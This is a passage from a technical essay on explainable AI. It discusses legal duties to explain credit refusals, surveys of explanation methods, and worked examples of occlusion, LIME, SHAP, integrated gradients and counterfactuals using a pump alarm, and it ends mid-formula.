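The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this rule to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender is not excused because its model is too complicated to understand. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023, it told lenders not to pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason doesn't fit. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop should give more detail than "purchasing history".

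In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before citing them. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B and does not depend on the circulars, so engineers still have to build a system that identifies the features that counted most against each applicant and turns them into accurate, specific reasons.

A lender operating in both Europe and the US may need two explanations for the same refusal. Suppose an applicant has a long record of missed payments but would have qualified with a slightly higher income. "You would have been approved with €200 more a month" might satisfy the European court, but it would probably fail in the US because it omits the missed payments.

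### What lenders put first

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, examined how such duties affect model choice. They interviewed 20 people who build, use or oversee AI in finance, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. One consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability "you would just not get the approval". Whether staff would use the system then tended to depend on ease of understanding, while cost and speed limited what was practical.

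One developer had built a credit model for a bank in Asia, using behavioural data such as app logins and cash-machine withdrawals. The bank's business team could not read the charts of feature attributions, so the developer sorted the features by hand according to whether their relationship to the outcome was direct, inverse or more complicated. The model helped the bank expand its credit-card base by 40%. Another participant said that regulators in the region rarely asked how such models worked.

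Two project managers at another bank said European banking regulators do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR contains such a ban. The belief may come from how supervisors approve models in practice, or from the bank's own caution.

The rankings are hard to interpret. Some participants ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, and most came from European institutions. The study describes the result as a "trilemma" between accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding, but these overlap, because making the model understandable is part of complying when the law requires an intelligible explanation. The interviews are more useful as evidence that regulation can stop a bank from deploying a model it can't explain.

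### Whether explanations serve the law's purposes

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that a right to an explanation may do affected people more harm than good. They first identify four purposes of the legal requirement that judges and officials give reasons: it makes them decide more carefully, helps the person affected to challenge the decision, respects both sides as people who act on reasons, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

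They argue that explanations of a model fail at the first three. A model computes the same output whether or not anyone will ask for reasons, so a duty to explain does not make it more careful. Attribution methods produce clues that experts must interpret, so they are of little use to a layperson preparing an appeal. The lender and the applicant also have opposing interests, and the lender can choose whichever explanation suits it. It is also doubtful that a machine can show respect by acknowledging anyone's autonomy.

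Explanations do achieve the fourth purpose, and this worries the researchers most. People comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with a justification, even an empty one, and language models can write convincing explanations of wrong answers. The applicant may gain only a stronger feeling that the refusal was fair.

The best reply is that people still make the important decisions. Bank staff choose the model, its features and the approval threshold, and the legal duty falls on the bank. Having to name the principal reasons for every refusal gives staff a motive to remove features they could not defend. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence designers and deployers, but expect the effect to be small. The finance interviews suggest that it can be substantial. However, the pressure interviewees described came mostly from regulators, so the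 interviews support explanations to regulators more clearly than explanations to applicants.

Applicants can also challenge a decision without understanding the model. Someone who learns that they were refused because of a missed payment can prove that they paid. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, issued two years after the paper, requires information in a form that a layperson can use and lets a court review a claim of trade secrecy. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that they offer no alternative, and without an explanation the applicant with the missed payment would not know what to dispute.

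An explanation that names the wrong feature can make a refusal look justified while the applicant spends months correcting something that did not affect the decision. The law can prevent this only if somebody checks the explanation against the model. The GDPR and Regulation B both require the real reasons, but neither prescribes a test of whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

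## What surveys of explanation methods cover and leave out

The law leaves engineers to choose an explanation method, and the obvious place to look for one is a survey paper, which groups the methods found in up to several hundred research papers. In the pump alarm example, the operator asked whether a wrong temperature reading could have caused the alarm, and a counterfactual explanation answered the question. A good survey would lead an engineer with that question to counterfactual methods.

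### How the surveys sort methods

Most surveys rely on the same few distinctions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists scope (local or global), timing (built into the model or post-hoc), type (such as feature scores, rules or counterfactuals) and dependence on the model. A model-specific method needs access to the model's internals, while a model-agnostic one needs only inputs and outputs. An engineer can settle some of these choices quickly. For example, a bank that rents a scoring model over the internet can't use a model-specific method.

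These distinctions still leave many methods to choose from. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for models that analyse tissue images, uses three of them and classifies most of the field's methods the same way, as post-hoc, model-specific and local.

Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, reviewed 381 papers as an introduction for researchers and practitioners. They gave four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify a model's outputs, to control the model, to improve it and to discover something new. The pump alarm's message is for control, but an engineer can't tell from that whether to compute a counterfactual or a feature score. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) was meant to let readers look up methods by problem, type of black box and desired explanation. This helps only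 readers who already know which explanation they want, and deciding that is usually the hard part.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 400 works and defined an AI system as explainable if it makes its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. They sorted post-hoc methods into six types: text, visual, local, example-based, simplifying and feature-relevance explanations. The types overlap because some describe an explanation's form and others its scope or content. For example, the heatmap that exposed the horse tags was a visual, local and feature-relevance explanation. The survey also lists nine goals, such as fairness and privacy awareness, with the main audience for each. It cites papers for each goal but doesn't name techniques, so engineers still have to work out which technique serves the goal.

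Of these surveys, Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023) come closest to giving a procedure for choosing a method. They reviewed 410 articles and divided the field into explaining the data, building an explainable model, explaining a finished model and assessing the explanations. Their roadmap starts with models that people can read directly and moves to model-specific or model-agnostic methods if the model is too complicated for that. They also compare 14 software packages by the kinds of data and explanation each one handles.

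An engineer could probably use this roadmap to get a tool working in an afternoon, but might be unable to tell whether its output was right. For eight of the 14 packages, the comparison lists no metric for evaluating explanations. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that reliable, systematic comparisons of methods are scarce, and they do not determine which method gives the best explanations.

Some recent surveys are narrower. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts explanation methods for language models by the model's architecture, as a guide to choosing among them. However, most current chatbots share the "decoder-only" architecture, which generates text one piece at a time, so the scheme does little to narrow the choice for an engineer who works with them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods by their mathematical properties and includes a checklist of what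 to report when using them. That should help an engineer who has already decided on attribution, but one who has only the operator's question would do better to start from the list of user questions that Liao and colleagues compiled at IBM.

### An engineering perspective

Hussain and colleagues wrote their survey for engineers. They divide the people who need explanations into three groups. End users ask how a system uses their data and whether they can challenge a decision. Ethicists and theorists ask about bias and harm. Engineers and mathematicians ask how the model was trained and tested and what happens if it malfunctions. The pump operator, who has five minutes to act on an output, doesn't fit well into any of these groups.

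For engineers, Hussain and colleagues propose a mathematical description of the model. It states the model's objective and scope, its variables, rules and assumptions, and the equations that connect inputs to outputs. It also covers the training and test data and the relevance of each feature. The pump alarm's description would fit on one page, with its formula as the only equation. They accept that engineers can only approximate how deep neural networks behave, so for those models the description is a good template for documentation but won't explain a particular output.

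They also treat feature relevance too simply, suggesting that a slight change in the most important feature can drastically change the output. In the pump alarm, vibration has the largest effect, yet switching it from normal to high doesn't sound the alarm when the pump is cool.

Hussain and colleagues use a self-driving car as their main example. They go through its components, from object detection to steering and braking, and list questions an engineer should be able to answer about each. Many of these questions are about design, such as which algorithm predicts movement and why the team chose it, and good documentation would answer them. They also review existing research on explaining each component. One study they cite found that passengers particularly need explanations after near-crashes and unexpected slowing.

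The surveys found no research on explaining how a car locates objects and predicts their movement. This gap matters because the Uber car in Tempe failed at that stage.

The survey contains no measurements of its own. Hussain and colleagues expect that explanations will take extra computing and may affect accuracy, but they leave both effects to future research. An engineer who has to fit an explanation into a car's control loop needs to know how many milliseconds it takes to generate.

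### Explanation engineering

Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, propose a discipline of "explanation engineering", named by analogy with requirements engineering. Its six stages set out what an engineer should do and in what order, whereas Hussain and colleagues cover what the engineer should describe. The table applies the stages to the pump alarm.

| Stage | What the team does | For the pump alarm |
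|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Identify the audiences, set goals and pair each goal with a metric | The operator should catch a stuck sensor; count correct decisions in simulated alarms |
| Negotiation | Settle conflicts between goals and drop unrealistic ones | The message must appear within 2 seconds, which rules out slow methods |
| Knowledge extraction | Choose an explanation method and run it | Find which normal reading would have silenced the alarm |
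| Explanation formulation | Put the result into a form the audience can use, with outside knowledge if necessary | Add the instruction to measure the casing |
| Interface design | Decide how and when to show it | Show it beside the alarm |
| Evaluation | Measure the result against the goals and revise | Compare with operators who see only the alarm |

Gomes and colleagues observe that engineers often stop after knowledge extraction. Most of the surveyed methods also belong to that stage. A method might show that temperature and heart rate led to a diagnosis, but a patient would still not know how those symptoms relate to the illness. Explaining that requires medical knowledge that someone has to add from outside the model.

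Their advice on choosing a method is less convincing. They recommend starting with LIME because it requires little, then running as many other model-agnostic methods as possible and comparing the results. But LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction from run to run, and when two methods conflict, comparing them doesn't show which is right. Gomes and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to measure how accurately an explanation describes a model. Some of their proposed metrics are also doubtful. For example, they suggest counting active users as a sign of trust, but a plant operator may have no choice about using the alarm. They illustrate the stages with short examples rather than a finished project, so nobody yet knows whether following the stages leads to better explanations.

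### What researchers publish

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues measured what explainability researchers work on. They searched the abstracts from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the relevant papers, which left 617. The model then answered 20 yes/no questions about what each paper claimed to do, without judging the work's quality.

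By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study.

Other reviews also report that such testing is rare. Of the 381 papers in Adadi and Berrada's review, only 5% focused on evaluating methods in any depth, a figure repeated in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). *A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo, 2026) found that human evaluation remains limited for models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. The 5% and the 11% measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether testing is becoming more common.

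The language model may have misread some papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), but with so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would be slightly larger than the 11% share of papers with user studies, although whether a paper ran one is probably among the easier questions to answer. The detailed results also include a 2025 conference that the main text doesn't mention.

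The choice of conferences probably matters more. When the researchers repeated the exercise on papers from 2025 at one computer vision conference and one language processing conference, about a fifth of the papers claimed to include a user study. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common, so the 11% applies only to machine-learning research on explanations.

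### What practitioners use

The same team sent a questionnaire to people with direct experience of explanation methods and analysed the answers of 34 who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. These respondents' choices differ noticeably from the topics of the conference papers.

| Method | What it provides | Papers mainly about it | Respondents who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each feature | 18% | 70.6% |
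| Concept-based explanation | The role of ideas people recognise, such as stripes in identifying a zebra | 31% | 29.4% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | An account of the computations inside the network | 19% | 11.8% |

The 24 respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. Of all 34 respondents, 52.9% said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Eight said they had not known which method to choose, which suggests that surveys of explanation methods had not solved this problem for them.

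Respondents were weakest at checking their explanations. Of the 34, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed their explanations were right because they matched expectations. Yet 26 respondents said the explanations had helped at least moderately. That may well be true, but people who accept an explanation because it matches their expectations will probably find it helpful whether or not it is correct.

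The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, the true share of practitioners behind the 44.1% could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Only six respondents worked in industry, while 24 were academics, so the survey is weak evidence about factories or banks. The researchers set aside another nine people who had used only interpretable models. All nine said these models had helped at least moderately, and seven said significantly. These ratings are better than those for post-hoc methods, but nine people are too few to support a comparison.

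### The argument for foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should spend less effort on new methods and more on working out what an explanation is for, what properties it needs, how to test it and how people will act on it. They are not calling for a halt to new methods or criticizing people who study the inside of models for scientific understanding. They would accept an automatic metric in place of human tests only after researchers show that it predicts how well people do a particular task. For example, before using a metric that rewards short explanations, the pump team should check that operators catch more stuck sensors when the message is shorter.

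Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections. Some researchers may think that existing methods are too flawed to build on and should be dropped in favor of exploring alternatives. Their reply, which seems right, is that foundations are goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, rather than theorems about today's methods.

Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, while foundations may take years. They reply that foundations will help more in the long run. This reply is less persuasive, because most of their own respondents reported some benefit from the methods they already had.

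Explanation researchers have no measure comparable to model accuracy, which showed deep-learning researchers whether a new technique was better. This fits the admission by Ali and colleagues that nobody can say which method explains best. Theory may still follow practice in explainable AI, as it did in deep learning, but the lack of such a measure is a strong reason for doubt.

The evidence does not fully support their claim that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. The questionnaire recorded only that many people did not know how to check an explanation, and some of them may never have come across a metric. Most of the packages that Ali and colleagues compared list none. If unfamiliarity is the reason, adding a faithfulness test to the common packages would help engineers sooner than a better definition of explanation would.

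## Methods that score the inputs behind a prediction

Feature attribution divides one prediction among the model's features. Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.70 for a pump with high vibration, high temperature and overdue service, and 0.05 for a pump with no warning signs. An attribution method must divide the difference of 0.65 among the features, and it can do so in more than one reasonable way because vibration and temperature interact.

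### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, replaces one feature with a reference value and records how far the output falls:

Score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Occlusion scores each input by replacing it with a neutral value and measuring how far the prediction falls. For example, replacing high vibration with normal vibration lowers the predicted risk from 0.70 to 0.20, so vibration scores 0.50. Temperature scores 0.40 and overdue service 0.05. For an image, a program slides a blank patch across the picture and records how far the model's output falls at each position. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, from one run on the original case and one for each feature.

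The pump's three scores add up to 0.95, although the risk rose by only 0.65. The 0.30 that comes from the interaction disappears when either reading returns to normal, so occlusion counts it twice. Starting from a healthy pump and setting one reading at a time to its observed value leaves the interaction out. Each occlusion score still correctly measures how far the output would fall if that reading alone were normal.

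### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the case by parts a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Switch off random selections of these parts to make, say, 5,000 variants, and run the model on each one.
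3. Weight each variant by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is a variant, π(z) is its closeness weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The pump has only eight possible variants, so LIME can use them all. Suppose the weight halves with each feature switched off, so that the original pump has weight 1 and a healthy pump has weight 1/8. The fit then gives vibration 0.40, temperature 0.30 and service 0.05. If the weight falls more steeply, the vibration and temperature scores approach the 0.50 and 0.40 that occlusion gives. If all the weights are equal, they drop to 0.35 and 0.25. An engineer has no obvious way to tell which setting is right. With the halving weights, the fitted sum gives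 0.67 for this pump instead of 0.70, because a weighted sum can't reproduce an interaction.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the variants and showing the user the result. The choice of parts also matters. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches of the image on and off won't explain why.

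LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

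### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture. Each participant's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join. For a prediction, the participants are the features and the proceeds are the change in the model's output.

Three features can join in six orders. In the pump alarm, only the order of vibration and temperature makes a difference.

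| Orders | Vibration adds | Temperature adds | Service adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with vibration before temperature | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Three with temperature before vibration | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Average (the Shapley values) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The 0.30 from the interaction goes to whichever of the two inputs is added later, so on average each gets half. The scores add up to exactly the rise in the prediction from 0.05 to 0.70.

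The usual formula groups the orders by which features have already joined:

φᵢ = Σ (c! (n − c − 1)! / n!) × (v(C with i) − v(C))

The sum runs over every combination C of the other features. C contains c of the n features, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C take their actual values. For vibration, the possible combinations are no features, temperature alone, service alone, and both. Vibration adds 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.50 to the output in these cases. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the weighted sum is again 0.35.

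In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought the use of Shapley values to explain predictions into wide use under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one score per feature, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties: the scores and a reference output add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also found the closeness weights that make LIME's fitting step return Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It gives the most weight to combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the features. With ten features, a combination containing one feature counts 70 times as much as a combination containing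 five.

Engineers often cite this uniqueness result as a reason to choose SHAP. However, the result holds only for a given definition of v(C), and because most models cannot run with features missing, someone must choose how to fill them in. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several methods that researchers had used. Each method gives its own unique Shapley values, which can differ widely from those of the others.

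The scores also depend on which output is explained. The figures above are for the risk. If the engineer instead explains the alarm, counted as 1 when it sounds and 0 when it doesn't, vibration and temperature get 0.50 each and service gets 0. A tool that explains the risk will therefore list overdue service as a reason for the alarm, even though overdue service did not contribute to it.

### Making the calculation affordable

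Calculating exact Shapley values for n features requires the model's output for 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for the pump's three features and over a billion for 30 features. Filling in the missing features from 100 reference cases instead of one multiplies the number of model runs by 100. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 combinations and 100 reference cases on a credit data set with ten features. Explaining the predictions for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person.

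Shapley values can be computed faster for decision trees. A tree puts a case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm, Tree SHAP, that in effect sends all the combinations of inputs down the tree together and tracks the proportion that reaches each leaf. It counts combinations of different sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently. The result has no sampling error. The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth, so a model with 1,000 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6 needs about 2.3 million basic steps.

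*Explainable AI for Trees* estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce reliable scores for a kidney-disease data set. The tree algorithm can also compute interaction scores, which separate what a feature does alone from what it does jointly with others. Computing these by sampling would have taken more than three years. For the pump, the interaction scores are 0.20 for vibration, 0.10 for temperature, 0.05 for service and 0.30 for vibration and temperature together, which describe the formula much better than a single score for each of the three features. But 30 features form 435 pairs, too many for anyone to read during a shift.

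Later algorithms are even faster. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the factor D² to D, and *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) ranks features using gradients that it computes in time proportional to the number of leaves.

Other models still depend on sampling, which also improved in 2026. Many estimators already used paired sampling, which tries each combination along with its opposite, where every feature is switched. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved why this works. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for opposite combinations, and pairing cancels out everything else. The pump's eight outputs form four such pairs, and the four differences are enough to calculate all three scores. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only these differences, and in their tests it was the most accurate when it could run the model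 many times. *ShapleyOG* (November 2026) applies the same principle with an adaptive statistical model. One of its tests used a budget of 4,096 evaluations on a data set with 111 features, which have about 2.6 × 10³³ possible combinations.

These advances bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley value for a chosen v(C), but the engineer still has to choose it.

### Integrated gradients and heatmaps

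Neural networks allow another shortcut, because software can quickly compute their gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Used directly as a score, it can miss an important feature. Suppose the risk predicted by a model rises with vibration up to a certain level and then stays flat. For a pump well above that level, the gradient is zero, even though vibration caused the whole rise in predicted risk.

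Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this with integrated gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual case x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

If the yes/no features in the pump formula can take values between 0 and 1, the gradient for vibration is 0.20 + 0.30T. T averages 0.5 along the path from a healthy pump to this one, so vibration scores 0.35. Temperature scores 0.25 and service scores 0.05. All three scores equal the Shapley values.

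Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3 in the case being explained and both 0 in the reference. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the path from the reference, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers in 2025 found three more sets of assumptions that single out integrated gradients, but each set fixes the path in advance.

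Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference, so engineers can check the arithmetic by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of that difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas working through a single order of the pixels for Shapley values takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

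Sundararajan and colleagues found a design fault when they applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another method for producing heatmaps, made the ones that exposed the horse tags. It starts with the output and passes its value back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's share is 0.6 and it received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 0.4 back to the first and 0.2 to the second.

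Grad-CAM uses the last layer that preserves the picture's layout. This layer contains many small maps, each responding to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps up, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the picture as a heatmap. The maps may be only 7 by 7 cells, which is one reason the heatmap can look coarse. Its values don't add up to the model's output. Averaging the gradients can also highlight places that didn't contribute to the prediction. A later version, HiResCAM, was designed to correct this.

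A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but not which feature in that part mattered. A bright patch on a weld could mean that the model responded to a crack, a shadow or the grain of the metal.

| Method | Access it needs | Typical cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per feature, plus one |
| LIME | Outputs only | Thousands of runs |
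| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | 2ⁿ runs for each reference case |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | A chosen number of combinations for each reference case |
| Tree SHAP | The structure of the trees | About T × L × D² steps |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Relevance propagation, Grad-CAM | The inside of the network | One pass forward and one back |

### Choosing the reference input

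The Shapley values above compare the pump with one that has no warning signs. But some pumps always run hot, perhaps because they move hot liquid. For such a pump, a sensible reference is a pump with a high temperature and no other warning signs, which has a risk of 0.15.

| | Reference with no warning signs | Reference that always runs hot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why is this pump riskier than a healthy one? | Why is this pump riskier than a hot-running pump usually is? |
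| Vibration | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 0.25 | 0 |
| Service | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Temperature now scores 0 because it is the same in the case and the reference, so it can't account for any difference between them. Vibration's score includes the whole interaction, because the pump is always already hot when vibration is added to the calculation.

Both sets of scores are correct. They come from the same model and the same output of 0.70, and each adds up exactly to the difference it is meant to explain. The first would help an operator who has never seen this pump, while the second would help a technician who knows that it runs hot and wants to know what has changed. Someone who reads the second set without knowing the reference could conclude that temperature played no part in the alarm and overlook a faulty thermometer.

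Many software tools use zero as the reference, which may have no special meaning. For example, a pump at zero degrees Celsius is close to freezing rather than in a healthy state. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero reference can produce strange scores for this reason. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with networks that simulate physical systems, recommends using the mean for quantities that cannot be zero, such as density. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference.

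For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a completely black reference. This works badly when the evidence is dark. A black crack in a weld, for example, has the same pixel values as the reference, so it scores zero however much it influenced the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* prefers a blurred or average image. A variable may also look important simply because it is far from the reference, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out.

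An engineer can use a set of past cases as the reference instead of a single case. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, if values for missing features are drawn from the whole set, each feature's score is the average of its scores against each case separately. For a plant where half the reference pumps are healthy and half run hot, vibration gets 0.425, temperature 0.125 and service 0.05. These scores explain why this pump is riskier than the plant's average, which may not be what the operator or the technician wants to know. Averaging the reference cases first saves time but is safe only for linear models.

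### Features that move together

Most of these methods feed the model combinations of input values that may never occur. If hot pumps nearly always vibrate, the training data contain few examples of a hot pump that doesn't. The model still makes a prediction for such a pump, but nobody has tested whether that prediction is accurate.

One alternative, called the conditional version, uses only realistic combinations of feature values. When temperature is missing, the method fills it in from past cases that resemble this one in the remaining features. The artificial version, often called interventional, fills in missing features without regard to the others.

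Scoring with realistic combinations of inputs can give credit to an input the model doesn't use, as *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) demonstrates with a two-feature model. In plant terms, suppose an alarm copies thermometer A, and thermometer B always matches A but isn't connected to the alarm. Half the pumps are hot, so the average output is 0.5. For a hot pump the output is 1, and the scores divide up the 0.5 difference from the average. With artificial combinations, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. With realistic combinations, each scores 0.25, because a high reading on B implies a high reading on A.

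Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect when they trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The realistic version gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a forbidden feature. They also found that when a patient shares no exact reading with any other patient in the data, any single reading identifies that patient, so all ten features get the same score.

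Janzing and colleagues argue for artificial combinations because an attribution is supposed to describe what the software does with its inputs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with realistic combinations but used artificial ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the artificial ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites financial-risk researchers who instead prefer realistic combinations, because artificial ones test a model where it never operates. It also describes how a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not in the artificial cases that LIME and Kernel SHAP produce. An engineer tracing a faulty sensor should probably still use artificial combinations, because realistic ones can give thermometer B a score and send someone to check an instrument that can't have set off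 the alarm. Realistic combinations are better for learning which readings carry information about the pump.

### Scores and repairs

If the temperature returned to normal, the predicted risk would fall by 0.40, which is more than temperature's Shapley value of 0.25, because the interaction would also disappear. This is only the effect on the model's output. Cooling the casing with a fan might stop the alarm while a worn bearing kept deteriorating. Replacing the bearing might lower both vibration and temperature, but the bearing has no score because it isn't a feature.

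Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the software's output and assume nothing about what causes what in the machine. To learn how a repair would affect the pump, the engineer needs an experiment or a causal model of the pump. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) builds causal knowledge into the scores. If vibration heats the pump, for example, the method can credit vibration with some of the effect of the high temperature. The accuracy of these scores depends on the engineer's account of the causes. Operators may also mistake ordinary scores for causal ones.

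### From scores to a ranked list

Few operators or loan applicants see the scores. Software typically sorts the features by score, keeps the three or four that contributed most to the outcome, and replaces each with a short phrase. It may also merge related features before sorting, which can change the order. Suppose missed payments score 0.12 against an applicant and three features about account balances score 0.06 each. Missed payments rank first if the features are listed separately, but merging the three balance features gives them a combined score of 0.18 and moves them to the top.

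The reference also affects the list. Suppose a refused applicant has missed two payments, as has the average applicant, but approved applicants have missed none. Missed payments score about zero and drop off the list if the reference is all applicants, but may be at the top if it is approved applicants. A lender that has to state its principal reasons therefore needs to choose the reference deliberately and record it.

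Sampling can change which inputs SHAP ranks highest, even when the model and the case stay the same. In a loan example from Hwang and colleagues, the top three reasons for a refusal in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the current account and credit history. The two lists share no inputs, so it is hard to see how both could be the principal reasons.

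Hwang and colleagues repeated explanations five times on four data sets, changing the sample of reference cases or retraining the model. The ranking of the features often changed, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. The usual measure of distance between two sets of scores could miss this, since two features with nearly equal scores can swap places even when neither score changes much. A better sampling method made the scores more consistent across repeats but left the rankings about as unstable. Condensing the reference cases into a few typical ones made the rankings more stable, but they sometimes differed sharply from those based on the full data.

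Fixing the random seed makes the software draw the same sample every time, so the list of reasons is repeatable but no more accurate. It is more useful to run the explanation several times and report only the reasons that keep appearing. This multiplies the computing time, which is a good reason to prefer models that allow a quick exact calculation.

The pump's list of high vibration, high temperature and overdue service is exact, but it doesn't show that the alarm needed both the high vibration and the high temperature. An operator who suspects the thermometer therefore can't tell from the list whether a wrong reading was enough to cause the alarm. Finding out requires a counterfactual, which takes one more run of the model with the temperature changed and doesn't need scores.

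## Counterfactuals, similar cases and models that can be read directly

The pump with high vibration, high temperature and overdue service has a risk of 0.70. An engineer can find a counterfactual, a small change that would stop the alarm, by returning one feature at a time to normal and running the model again.

| Feature returned to normal | Risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.20 | Silent |
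| Temperature | 0.30 | Silent |
| Service | 0.65 | Sounds |

A wrong reading of either vibration or temperature could therefore have caused the alarm, and a wrong service record could not.

### Searching for the nearest input

Most models have too many possible inputs to try them all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the task into a search that ordinary training software can carry out. It looks for the input x′ that minimises

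λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

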